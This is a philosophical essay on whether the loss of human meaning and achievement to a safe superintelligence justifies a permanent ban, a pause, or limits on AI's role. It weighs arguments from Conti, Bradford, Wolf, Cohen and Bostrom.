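# Whether the loss of meaning and achievement justifies never building superintelligence or only limiting its role

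## The objection, the four options and the values at stake

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute petition with more than 71,000 signatures, uses a similar definition. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, says many leading AI companies aim to build such a system in the coming decade.

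Most arguments against building superintelligence concern safety, but the meaning-centred objection is that even a safe and beneficial superintelligence would destroy or shrink what makes human lives meaningful. If machines made the discoveries, cured the diseases and wrote the better books, people would have little left to accomplish and little would depend on them. People who find this troubling disagree about what to do. Some would never build superintelligence, while others would limit its role, enhance humans to keep pace with it, or build it and look for meaning elsewhere.

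### The objection with safety granted

The institute's worries range from economic obsolescence and loss of dignity to loss of control and human extinction. If a superintelligence does what we want, extinction and loss of control are no longer worries, but obsolescence still is, because it results from the system working well.

*Big Tech's War on Human Achievement*, a recent Compact essay by Gregory Conti, makes this objection. Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton and is an editor at the magazine, expects astonishing results from AI. But he objects that each problem a machine solves leaves one fewer on which a person can show diligence and intellect, and that we have always wanted poets as well as poetry. He also argues from vocation, meaning work that satisfies because it makes a real contribution. A surgeon gets a sense of purpose from healing the sick, and one who operated only to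 feel purposeful, without caring whether the patients recovered, would never get that feeling. Once a machine operates better than any surgeon, Conti reasons, nobody can keep believing that the work matters, and only hobbies remain.

A surgeon today may know of a better one in another city and carry on without being discouraged. But the better surgeon cannot be in every operating theatre, whereas software can, so the argument is stronger against superintelligence than against talented rivals.

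Eliezer Yudkowsky, better known for warning that AI could kill everyone, made a related complaint in *Amputation of Destiny*. In Iain Banks's Culture novels, well-meaning machine Minds run a society whose people live in perfect health for about four hundred years. Yudkowsky compares the Minds with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who could have beaten the White Witch without the four children. The Minds don't need the humans' help either. He asks whether readers would prefer the same health and wealth without the Minds. When an imagined critic objects that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest, he answers that the Minds are then a drawback people accept to get those benefits.

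Even a system that does what we want would cause some loss of meaning and achievement, because our wants conflict. A cancer researcher wants the disease cured and also wants to help cure it. If a machine delivers the cure tomorrow, the researcher can no longer help find it.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Conti's Princeton colleague, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, replies that this pessimism assumes machines will exhaust everything worth doing. Solving a problem in mathematics often raises questions that nobody could formulate before. He adds that less compulsory work would leave more time for family, friendship, learning, art and public service. Much of his case rests on doubt that AI will invent new concepts, but a system that outdid the best mathematicians at nearly everything would presumably be quicker with the new questions too. His point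 about family and friendship still holds, because those relationships don't depend on outperforming anyone.

### Four responses

Permanent forgoing is a decision never to build superintelligence, while a pause is a halt that its supporters intend to end. Campaigners have moved towards firmer language: *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a shift from "pause" to "prohibition" by late 2025. Yet the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute proposes could be lifted once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. If safety is granted, only public buy-in is still needed, so signing the statement does not commit anyone to permanent forgoing. Conti calls for a pause in frontier development and does not explicitly ask for a permanent ban, but his argument gives governments no criterion for ending the pause.

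A pause delays cures and discoveries, whereas never building superintelligence gives up whatever only it would have found. A pause helps with the loss of meaning only if something useful happens during it, such as schools and professions adjusting. Someone who thinks no adjustment would help has no reason to settle for a pause.

Restricting AI's role means allowing very capable AI but barring it from some domains, kinds of agency or kinds of intervention. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft promotes a "humanist superintelligence", which *Pathways to AGI* summarises as technology that far exceeds human performance but keeps to a clear purpose in the service of people. That idea alone does not meet the objection, because a machine that did all medical research would serve people very well. To protect achievement, a restriction would have to leave some of the work to humans. Klainerman wants AI in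 mathematics to work under researchers who set the goals and judge the results, and he would build powerful tools instead of superintelligence. Yudkowsky suggests keeping superintelligences off the humans' "playing field".

Human enhancement raises human abilities by biological or technical means. Yudkowsky thinks the people of the Culture ought to grow into Minds themselves, at what he calls a eudaimonic rate, a pace compatible with a flourishing life. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar who writes on the philosophy of technology, considers fusing people with machines, which he calls the "Cyborg Utopia". He sees real arguments for it but doubts that it would be practical, or as attractive as it first appears.

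The remaining response is to build superintelligence and find meaning in things that do not require humans to be the most capable. Danaher leans this way. He favours a "Virtual Utopia", in which people pursue their projects in worlds that technology creates and sustains. He holds this view though he accepts much of the objection, and his list of threats from automation includes machines blocking human achievement and making people passive recipients of well-being. He also thinks that work is bad for most people most of the time, and would hasten its end.

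### Achievement

How much superintelligence would take from us depends on what an achievement is. The leading account comes from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who published a book on the subject in 2015. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. An acorn's growth into an oak has a process and a product, but no one has achieved anything. A climber who struggles to the top of Everest achieves something that a passenger who arrives by helicopter does not.

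The product of an achievement need not have value in itself. Bradford observes that being on top of a mountain or crossing a finish line has none. Difficulty matters, and it varies with the person. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most adults, but it is one for Jim, who has one arm. An achievement also requires competence, which rules out flukes. Danaher, who restates the account in *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), gives the example of a lottery winner, who went through a process, got a product and beat long odds but exercised no skill. An achievement can still involve luck if the person's competence contributes enough, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an example.

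Bradford argues that difficulty is good, even though we spend so much effort avoiding it. She draws on perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. Difficult activity exercises the will, and competent activity exercises reason. She considers the objection that washing clothes by hand is difficult, yet nobody seems to have a reason to take it up. But people bake bread and brew beer when better bread and beer are easy to buy, so they do seem to value some difficulty for its own sake. She concedes that difficulty is not the most valuable thing and that obligations to others often give stronger reasons.

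On this account, superintelligence would not abolish achievement simply by existing. Helicopters did not make Everest easy to climb, and a proof that a machine could find in a second would still be hard for a human to find unaided. But an easier way to get the result would always be available, in every field. Achievements could also lose some of their value, because Bradford holds that a valuable product makes an achievement even more valuable. A biologist who works for ten years on a cure that a machine could have supplied on the first day still struggles and shows skill, but can hardly take credit for the lives saved. The loss is therefore greatest in work like medicine, where much of the value lies in the result, and least in mountaineering.

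*Not Always Worth the Effort* (*Pacific Philosophical Quarterly*, 2019) replies that the difficulty-based view of achievement is too narrow because it rests on one capacity, the will. It proposes instead that an achievement is an activity that fully exercises or expresses any of a range of human capacities, so a fine poem that came easily could qualify. If that is right, superintelligence threatens achievement only to the extent that it leads people to stop using their capacities, and the difficulty of the tasks matters less.

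### Meaning

Meaning is the value a life has through engagement with worthwhile things, as distinct from how pleasant the life is. The best-known account comes from the philosopher Susan Wolf, whose Tanner Lectures, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), propose that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must care about something that deserves it and actively engage with it. Wolf's example is a mother who stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume because she wants the wings to stand out at a good angle. She does this out of love for her child, who is worth loving, rather than out of self-interest or duty.

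Wolf argues that caring is not enough by varying the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemn to roll a stone uphill for ever. In Wolf's version, the gods also inject him with a substance that makes him love stone-rolling, so he is fulfilled even though his labour is futile. Wolf thinks his life still lacks something desirable, as would a life that revolved around a pet goldfish. Worth without caring is not enough either, because an alienated assembly-line worker may know that the work is valuable and still feel that life lacks meaning.

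An earlier formula of Wolf's adds a condition. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) reproduces in a lecture handout, a meaningful life is "actively and at least somewhat successfully engaged" in projects of positive value. Three figures fall short of it: the Blob is not active, the Useless person's projects have no value, and the Bankrupt person does not succeed. Conti's forecast of boredom, idleness and consumption matches the Blob. He also fears that only hobbies will remain, which is a fear of uselessness, but Wolf is less severe about hobbies than he is. She thinks crosswords have no independent value but philosophy and basketball do, so on her view games can have value.

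The example of a mother sewing a winged costume for her daughter shows where superintelligence would most threaten meaning. If a machine could make better wings in a minute, the mother's love might seem a reason to let it. But Wolf counts creating, protecting, promoting and honouring what one loves among the forms of active engagement. Machines could take over much of the protecting and promoting, but honouring is harder to delegate, and the child may care who sewed the costume.

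Achievement is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. In another of Wolf's cases, someone copies out *War and Peace* by hand. The task is difficult and done competently, but she doubts that it gives life meaning. She treats sitting with a sick and irritable brother for an hour as the sort of thing that does, although it produces nothing.

### Welfare and value pluralism

The value weighed against these goods is welfare, which here means health, length of life, comfort and happiness. Many philosophers would define welfare more broadly and count achievement as part of it. The narrow definition keeps the two separate so that we can ask how much welfare a given amount of achievement is worth.

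That question presupposes value pluralism, the view that several different things are good in themselves, so that we may have to trade them against one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts it with monism, on which there is a single ultimate value. A monist who holds that only pleasure matters treats achievement as a means to pleasure, and would see no loss if a safe superintelligence kept everyone happy. The objection therefore depends on either pluralism or a single value of another kind, such as the exercise of human capacities. Pluralism alone doesn't settle how much achievement matters relative to other values, though some theories rank one value above any quantity of another. Pluralism can also explain regret. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option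 not taken, because it was good in a different way. So Conti's grief at the passing of human scholarship may be entirely reasonable even if the choice that caused it was correct.

### From the loss to a ban

Even if superintelligence would erode achievement and meaning, concluding that nobody should ever build it requires three further premises.

1. Forgoing superintelligence would preserve achievement over the long run. This is false if the ban would eventually fail, or if weaker AI would take over the same work anyway.
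2. No milder measure would preserve achievement about as well. This is false if restricting AI's role, enhancing humans or changing where people look for meaning would leave them with nearly as much that is worth doing.
3. What forgoing preserves outweighs what it gives up. This is false if the stagnation cost, meaning the disease, early death and undiscovered knowledge that superintelligence would have prevented, is worse than the loss of achievement.

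An objector who can defend only two of them may still have a good case for a pause or a restriction, but not for giving up superintelligence permanently.

Conti's own examples cast doubt on the claim about preservation. He was left deflated by Claude, which he says cannot yet write papers at the top level. Klainerman reports that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and that Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had "annihilated" his field of research. A ban that applied only to superintelligence would leave such systems in use. Extending the ban to them would protect more achievement but give up more of AI's benefits, so it would be harder to justify.

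Danaher and Yudkowsky both accept that capable machines can crowd out human agency, but neither concludes that we should never build them, because both think a milder response could be enough. Danaher thinks that people could live well in virtual worlds. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who accuses him of wanting no minds smarter than human. He denies this and asks only that people now alive be able to grow up first.

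## The case for never building superintelligence, and whether it would preserve what it values

Calls to give up a technology for good are older than today's AI. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made one in *Wired* in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had in mind genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter atom by atom), because their products might copy themselves and escape control. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions.

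Most of Joy's case rests on the risk of extinction, so most of it no longer applies if we assume that superintelligence would be safe. A concern about purpose remains. The passage that first alarmed him describes kindly rulers who use machines to meet everyone's physical needs and give everyone a wholesome hobby. Life becomes so purposeless that the rulers have to engineer people not to mind. The passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people, but Joy still saw some merit in its reasoning. Joy also writes that people need meaningful challenges and enough scope in their lives to be happy, but he offers this as advice on how to live after relinquishment, not as the reason for it.

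Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, came closer to the meaning-centred objection in 2003. In *Enough*, he imagines a girl whose parents bought her a set of genes before she was born. At sixteen she feels unaccountably happy and cannot tell whether she is falling in love or whether an artificial chromosome is raising her serotonin. According to *Germline Warfare*, The Nation's review of the book, McKibben would worry even if the technology worked as promised. He fears that no human meaning would survive cures for poverty, illness and death, because he thinks meaning comes from confronting our limits, above all our mortality.

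McKibben would keep antibiotics and computers. He wants to stop at a threshold, and he thinks curing the sick and feeding the hungry need only the steady, uncontroversial progress of medicine and science. Bailey, in the hostile review *Enough already*, read him as wanting biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics halted. On either reading, his argument is similar to the one against building superintelligence, since both hold that we should refuse a technology even though its benefits are real.

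Gregory Conti makes the clearest recent case for never building superintelligence. In his essay on achievement he asked for a pause, but in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, published in Compact, he wants to end its pursuit altogether. He also wants to limit the spread of existing AI that imitates human personality and competes with human authors and artists. He rejects developing the technology now and regulating it later as "technocratic hubris".

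Conti's best point is that people cannot simply decline to use superintelligence. Fifteen years ago, only a third of American mobile-phone owners had a smartphone. Now it is close to impossible to hold many jobs without one, though Congress never required anybody to buy one. AI has had a similar effect on essay-writing. Students cheat with it so much that Conti thinks assigning papers is pointless, so honest students also lose the chance to have a specialist read their considered thoughts. If powerful technologies spread this way, people who dislike superintelligence could not protect themselves by ignoring it, and would need a collective decision to protect them.

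Meaning is only part of Conti's case. He also expects governments to stop respecting citizens who have no economic or military value, and he thinks capitalism and free speech would not survive. A reader could reject everything he says about achievement and still agree with his conclusion.

Danaher, whose preference for virtual worlds puts him on the other side of the policy question, supplies the fullest diagnosis of the harm. He lists five threats that automation poses to human flourishing:

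- It blocks human achievement.
- It makes the world more opaque and encourages a new kind of superstition about technology.
- It distracts us and monopolises our attention.
- It manipulates and dominates us, which undermines our autonomy.
- It turns us into moral patients, meaning passive recipients of well-being who do not bring about change ourselves.

Distraction and manipulation were already common complaints about phones and social media when Danaher published the list in 2019. A ban on superintelligence would not change either problem, and a superintelligence that did what we want might even reduce them. But a well-behaved system could worsen blocked achievement, opacity and passivity by doing its work well. Danaher recommends managing our relationship with technology carefully rather than banning any of it.

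*The Solved World*, an essay on The Slow Panic's newsletter site, takes the point about passivity further. It argues that a slave whose master never punishes her is still a slave, because her situation depends on his goodwill. People whose lives were managed by a benevolent superintelligence would be in a similar position, and any areas it set aside for human decision would be "enclosures". This argument applies to limiting superintelligence's role as well as to full automation, so it is unusually helpful to anyone who wants a ban. But the comparison fails if people could switch the system off, since a slave cannot dismiss her master. The essay also endorses curing disease and extending lifespans, and it does not call for a ban.

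Very few authors defend a permanent ban on superintelligence on grounds of meaning alone. The best-known advocates of a long ban, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue for it on grounds of safety in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the treaty they propose would have unlimited duration, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses guide the world through the transition. Conti comes closest to defending a ban for the sake of meaning, but he has other reasons too. Anyone making the case for "never" therefore has to draw on arguments that were mostly made for other purposes.

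### The availability argument

Conti's fear that people will stop believing in their work does not depend on their using the machine. It is enough that they could press the enter key and get the same or a better outcome. That suggests an argument on which superintelligence would do its damage simply by being available:

1. Much of what people do matters to them because the result matters and depends on their effort.
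2. Once a superintelligence exists, anyone can have the same result, or a better one, in a moment by asking.
3. From then on, human effort makes no difference to whether the result is there to be had. It is optional.
4. People who know this cannot go on believing that their effort matters for the result.
5. Work of this kind therefore becomes a pastime, and people lose the goods that came with being needed.
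6. Abstaining from the machine does not help, because everyone knows that they could stop abstaining. Only its absence would help.

If all six steps are right, the argument supports nothing short of a ban. Conti's experience illustrates the fourth step. He gave Claude some primary sources for an article he was planning, and within minutes it came close to the conclusions he had intended to argue for. He was free to ignore its output and write the article himself, but knowing this didn't comfort him.

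In *Everyone a Darcy*, a newsletter reply to Conti, barlowjon disputes the fourth step by pointing out that people still struggle to become virtuosos even though the violin has been "solved". Learners in many disciplines work through problems that somebody has already solved, and the work changes them. These examples show that effort can be worthwhile when it makes no difference to the result. They don't show that this is true of all effort, because a patient wants a working kidney, while a violinist's audience wants to hear a person play.

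The same reply gives Mr Darcy from *Pride and Prejudice* as an example of a man with a vocation and no profession. He looks after his estate, serves as a magistrate and takes responsibility for the people who depend on him. But this example helps Conti, because a superintelligence could run the estate and judge the disputes better than Darcy does, and his tenants would no longer need him. He would still have his marriage, his friends and his gardening.

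A more serious difficulty comes from an idea Conti himself borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, that some states come only as by-products of aiming at something else. His surgeon's sense of purpose is one of them, since it depends on her caring about her patients. If she votes for a permanent ban on superintelligence so that surgeons will still be needed, she is voting to keep a better treatment from her patients to preserve her own sense of purpose. This goes against the concern for them that gave her work its meaning.

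A defender of the ban can answer that, once it is in force, the patients' need is real. Governments could have spent more on medical research, but nobody thinks this makes surgeons' work today a mere game. This seems right, so a ban could preserve the sense of being needed. But the people who vote for the ban and keep it in force would need a reason that outweighs the patients' interests.

The availability argument is therefore weakest in medicine, where being needed matters most to the people who do the work. It is more persuasive in history, philosophy or pure mathematics, where few people suffer if humans take longer to get the answer. But keeping machines out of those fields could provide much of the same protection.

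### The conservative argument

G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher at Oxford, makes a different argument in his posthumous essay *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argues that a valuable thing gives us reason to keep that very thing, not merely to maintain the total amount of value in the world. A museum that burned a good painting to make room for a slightly better one would increase the value of its collection but still do something regrettable. Cohen did not think this reason always outweighs others, and he did not want to conserve injustice.

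Cohen was not writing about AI, but his view is easy to apply to it. Superintelligence would replace much of human intellectual life, with its disciplines, apprenticeships and rivalries, with something that produces better results. Conti describes this as astrophysics without astrophysicists. If intellectual life is valuable as it exists now and Cohen is right, we have a reason to protect it even if the replacement is better, and so a reason not to build superintelligence.

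Part of this argument's appeal is that it requires only a loss that no gain elsewhere could make up for, not that human effort would become pointless. In Life & Letters (2026), the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes freezing about once a week at the prospect that everyone will lose their job, and wonders whether automation foretells an irreparable loss of value. A good answer about universal basic income or leisure would not settle that question.

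The standard reply to arguments that favour the way things are now is the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in *The Reversal Test* (2006). The test applies to someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence. If they think it would also be bad to decrease it, they are claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and they owe us an explanation of why. Without one, we should suspect status quo bias, a preference for the present state merely because it is the present state.

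Someone who objects to more capable machines, and would also object to losing the ones we have, must explain why the level of machine capability in late 2026 is ideal. Conti avoids this problem because he thinks we have already gone too far and would prefer less capable machines. McKibben does have to answer, since he would keep computers and go no further, and his explanation is that there is a threshold. A similar argument could place a threshold for AI at the human level, because machines weaker than people mostly help them, while machines stronger than people at everything can replace them. This is a respectable answer, but it puts the line at human ability, not at AI's level this year.

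Cohen's own position survives Bostrom and Ord's test better than one might expect. They ask whether a change would have better consequences overall, and Cohen could agree that it would but still refuse to make it, because he openly defends a bias towards existing value.

Cohen's view cannot support a permanent ban, because his reason to protect existing things applies to whatever valuable things exist at the time. If superintelligence arrived and people built good lives around it, his argument would then favour keeping those lives as they were. Conti's comparison of society with a home cannot support a permanent ban either. A home can take a new wing or a new roof over the decades but cannot survive burning down overnight, so the objection is to the speed of change, and a slow enough transition would meet it.

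### Whether discovery and meaning would continue

Even if a ban on superintelligence holds, it will preserve achievement only if people go on achieving things. There is some reason to doubt this for discovery, which objectors value highly, because it may be getting harder.

The main evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity in several areas, including computer chips, crop yields and medicine, by dividing the rate of improvement by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity fell in almost every area. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every thirteen years.

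Progress continued because the number of researchers kept rising, and Jones has since studied what happens when it cannot. *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) starts from models in which growth comes from new ideas and ideas come from people. If the population shrinks steadily, each generation adds fewer ideas than the one before, and the total stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. Living standards then level off while the population dwindles. Fertility is already below replacement in most rich countries. Jones's result is theoretical and depends on fertility staying low, but anyone proposing a permanent ban has to consider this possibility because the ban would still apply in the very long run.

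Harder discoveries might be greater achievements, since on Gwen Bradford's account difficulty makes an achievement more valuable. But if it now takes eighteen people to do what one person used to do, each can take credit for less. A ceiling on knowledge would not affect achievements like raising a family, climbing a mountain or writing a novel. It would threaten only discovery and invention, and even there a ban on superintelligence would leave weaker AI to make up for some of the missing researchers.

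Early death also cuts projects short. Someone who dies at thirty-five with a half-finished book loses an achievement as well as years of life, so any death that superintelligence would have prevented counts against a ban by the objector's own standards.

But humans would still make progress after a ban, and people alive today would have plenty left to discover. Medicine improved enormously without superintelligence, and Bloom and his colleagues found that progress had come to require more research effort, not that it had ended.

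There is also some evidence that people can find life meaningful without great wealth. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), by the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, used the 2007 Gallup World Poll, which covered about 140,000 people in 132 countries and asked whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning.

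This gives supporters of the ban only limited evidence that people can give up material gains without losing meaning. The study compares countries at one moment, so it cannot show that getting richer reduces meaning, and it measured meaning with a single question. More importantly, Oishi and Diener found that religion explained part of the difference between countries. Religious belief does not depend on humans being the most capable beings, so this finding also suggests that people could find meaning in a world with superintelligence.

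### Mortality

If a superintelligence did what we want, we would probably ask it to defeat ageing. Some philosophers think that mortality gives life its structure. If they are right, a ban would preserve something valuable by leaving us mortal.

Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, argues in First Things' *L'Chaim and Its Limits* that mortality has four benefits. It keeps us interested, since a tennis player would hardly enjoy a career with 25 per cent more games. It makes us serious, because a deadline spurs us to do something worthwhile. The Stream's *How Terribly Strange to Be Seventy* summarises the other two: love and beauty depend on our finitude, and so does virtue, since courage requires something to risk. Kass contrasts us with Homer's gods, who are eternally young and live frivolous lives as spectators of ours.

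Kass concedes that there is no virtue in the death of a child or a young adult. He also allows that the desire for understanding and the best sorts of friendship may not need mortality as a spur, so a longer life might simply benefit them. Superintelligence most directly threatens scientific and scholarly work, which is largely a pursuit of understanding. So on Kass's own view, staying mortal would do the least for scientists and scholars, who have the most to lose from superintelligence.

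Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. In the Karel Čapek play that gave the paper its title, an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at age 42 for three hundred years. She is bored and cold, and she refuses to take more. Williams distinguished desires that assume we'll be alive, such as wanting dinner, from "categorical" desires, which give us a reason to stay alive at all. Over an endless life, he thought, a person of constant character would run out of categorical desires, while a person whose character kept changing might have no reason to care about the stranger she would eventually become.

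Samuel Scheffler added in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that our values depend on scarcity. We rank our pursuits because we cannot do everything, and we understand a life as passing through stages and coming to an end. Without that limit, he argued, it isn't clear that we would still value things as we do.

Both arguments concern life without end, so they give little reason to oppose living to 150 or curing cancer. A person free of ageing could still die in an accident, and a superintelligence that did what we want would let people stop living when they had had enough, as Elina Makropulos did. In *Life extension and the burden of mortality*, Andrea Sauchelli rejects the case for mortality more directly, finding nothing substantial in Kass's arguments against living longer. Even critics of radical life extension tend to welcome its more ordinary forms. A bioethics report that raised concerns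 about the quest for a deathless existence still heartily approved two of the three ways of lengthening life, according to a review in The New Atlantis.

One reply to the point about stopping when we've had enough resembles the availability argument. *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (First Things, 2009), a comment on Kass, doubts that an act of will could replace natural necessity in bringing about death. On this argument, old age reconciles people to dying because death is inevitable. Once death is optional, nobody can accept it in the same way, so the option destroys the good that Kass describes.

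This may well be true of individuals. But the same comment ends by suggesting that people cannot choose mortality for the sake of love or greatness. If individuals cannot make that choice, it is hard to see how a society could make it by banning superintelligence, and then keep the ban every time a voter's child fell ill.

### A freeze or a rollback

The objection often assumes that only humans can do hard intellectual work, but a ban would begin in a world where AI can already do some of it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize attached. According to Klainerman, the work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents. He thinks the solution teaches us little about real fluids, because it concerns a version of the problem with a specially designed external force.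 But he takes the effect on mathematicians seriously, especially on doctoral students, who learn to do research by extending other people's results and can now ask an AI to do much of that for them.

How much a ban would preserve depends on what it prohibits. A ban on superintelligence alone would preserve little, because it would still allow a system that far exceeded the best humans in mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis but not in much else. Developers could extend such systems to one profession after another before reaching the prohibited level.

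A freeze would stop AI at its late-2026 level and protect whatever AI at that level leaves to people. On Klainerman's view, that includes the most important part of mathematics, which is deciding which questions matter and inventing the concepts that answer them. A freeze would also keep the tools that might offset falling research productivity. But it would not help with student essays or Conti's sense of deflation, and the effects of the frozen systems would keep growing for years as people found new uses for them.

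The best reason for preferring a freeze to no ban is that, under a freeze, people displaced from one field can still move to another. A discouraged mathematician can take up physics or teaching. Superintelligence would displace people from nearly every field at once, leaving almost nowhere that needed their effort. The remaining fields become more valuable as their number shrinks, so having already lost some is no reason to give up the rest.

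A rollback would withdraw systems that people already use. Conti proposes a partial one, aimed at AI that imitates people and competes with them in producing text, audio and images. Unlike a freeze, it would let teachers assign essays again and let readers trust that a person had written a letter. That trust matters to Conti because a grandmother's letters tell us about her only if the words are hers. Specialised tools for medicine or engineering could presumably stay.

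But a rollback would have to take something away from people who have come to rely on the machines, and it would not restore the state of mind people had in 2020. A mathematician would still know that machines had once settled problems in her field, and that only a law kept her from their answers. Still, forbidding the machines would probably be better for people's sense of being needed than leaving them available.

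A rollback would protect more than a freeze but require a greater sacrifice. Today's systems already do many tasks in a moment, so a supporter of the meaning-centred objection who accepts the availability argument has little reason to stop at a freeze. The people with the strongest reason for a ban are therefore also committed to the version that requires the greatest sacrifice.

### Not now and never

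Much of this supports delaying superintelligence rather than never building it. Delay has what economists call option value, because it keeps the choice open until we know more. If we don't build superintelligence this year, we can still build it next year, but once we build it, we probably cannot return to a world in which nobody knows how. Conti's account of the smartphone suggests that we could not easily stop using it either. This is a reason to wait, provided that we expect to learn something in the meantime.

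We could learn quite a lot about meaning from weaker AI, without building superintelligence. Mathematicians are finding out whether their work still feels worth doing when a machine can produce proofs, and universities are finding out whether oral examinations can replace essays. The availability argument will be weaker if mathematicians adjust within a decade and students learn to think in other ways, and stronger if they don't.

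Bostrom's paper shows how the choice between "not now" and "never" works, although he built it for safety. In his simplest model, launching at once lengthens the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people now alive if

risk of universal death < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. With safety granted the risk is zero, and the condition becomes q₁/q₀ > m₁/m₀. Never building comes out ahead only if the quality of life falls by a larger factor than the death rate does. If superintelligence cut the death rate to a tenth, for example, a year of life would have to be worth less than a tenth of what it is worth now. Few objectors think that the loss of achievement is as bad as that, though some might reject a sum that trades meaning for years at all.

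Bostrom then assumes that safety improves over time, so waiting has a benefit. Usually the best plan is a limited delay. In his model, never launching is best only in the rare case where the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves. We can replace safety in this model with readiness for a world with superintelligence. If schools, professions and customs get better at giving people something to do, then a delay is worthwhile but should eventually end. Never building superintelligence is right only if the loss is very large and no amount of preparation would reduce it.

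The availability argument is the only one here that could justify never building superintelligence, because a machine that can do everything in a moment will be just as discouraging in a hundred years. But the argument depends on a prediction about what people can believe about their own work, and nobody has tested that prediction on people who grew up with such machines. Even someone who finds the argument convincing therefore has reason to leave open whether superintelligence should ever be built.

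Waiting also has irreversible effects, because people who die during a delay never get the benefits. Option value therefore cannot justify putting off the decision forever while we gather evidence, but it does support a ban with conditions for lifting it. Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, once proposed a similar ban on inheritable changes to human genes. The Nation reports that he wanted the ban to be absolute, though he was not sure that we should never cross the threshold. He wanted society to have to make the case for crossing it, and to repeal the ban when it thought the time had come.

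## The case for limiting what AI does instead of forgoing it

A ban on superintelligence would deny patients treatments partly to protect historians and mathematicians, who have a better case for protection than surgeons do. It seems simpler to limit AI by domain, allowing it in medicine but not in fields such as history and mathematics. A limit by kind would allow capable tools but no machines with goals of their own. Under a limit by distance, a very powerful system would guard the basic conditions of human life and otherwise leave people alone.

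Most advocates of such limits are worried about safety. Their proposals may still protect achievement, but we have to check how much of them would remain if safety were no longer a concern.

### Limits by domain

One way to limit AI is to use it only in fields where people mainly want results, such as medicine and materials science. People would still handle art, politics, moral choices and perhaps some kinds of research, even if a machine would do them better. The aim is to protect achievements that matter largely because a person did the work.

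Mustafa Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" is the best-known proposal of this type. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes systems that each specialise in a domain and have limited autonomy. The three applications he names are a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, a medical superintelligence, and plentiful clean energy. He thinks the medical system is a few years away. His team's diagnostic software solved 85 per cent of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solve about 20 per cent at most.

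Suleyman argues mainly from safety. He says nobody he has met can explain how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter than us, and he expects narrower systems to be easier to control. In a companion article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, he insists that AI must remain subordinate to humanity forever. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman writes only a few lines about meaning, saying he wants AI to support human roles instead of taking them away and hopes restrictions will "leave precious space for human flourishing".

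His design does little to secure that space. He lists domains that AI should enter and promises to name more, but names none that it should stay out of. He is most eager to open medicine, where people who lose their role lose the most. He doesn't keep AI out of art either, since his AI companion would be a "creative sounding board". Someone who wants to protect achievement needs a list of domains that machines may not enter.

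Some religious communities have started to set limits on AI. According to The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI*, a group of Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, to discuss keeping AI out of schools and homes. They argue that studying the Torah requires *ameilut*, or toil, and fear a future in which machines do all the studying. Other Haredi groups mocked the attempt and said AI had kosher uses. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), DZ Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology at the Shalom Hartman Institute, opposes AI-written sermons. He thinks religious people want at least one space free of machines. In the same article, Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University, says AI should not resolve rabbinic debates.

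The argument from toil would apply even if the machines were safe and never made a mistake. These limits also do little harm, since no one's health suffers when a rabbi writes his own sermon.

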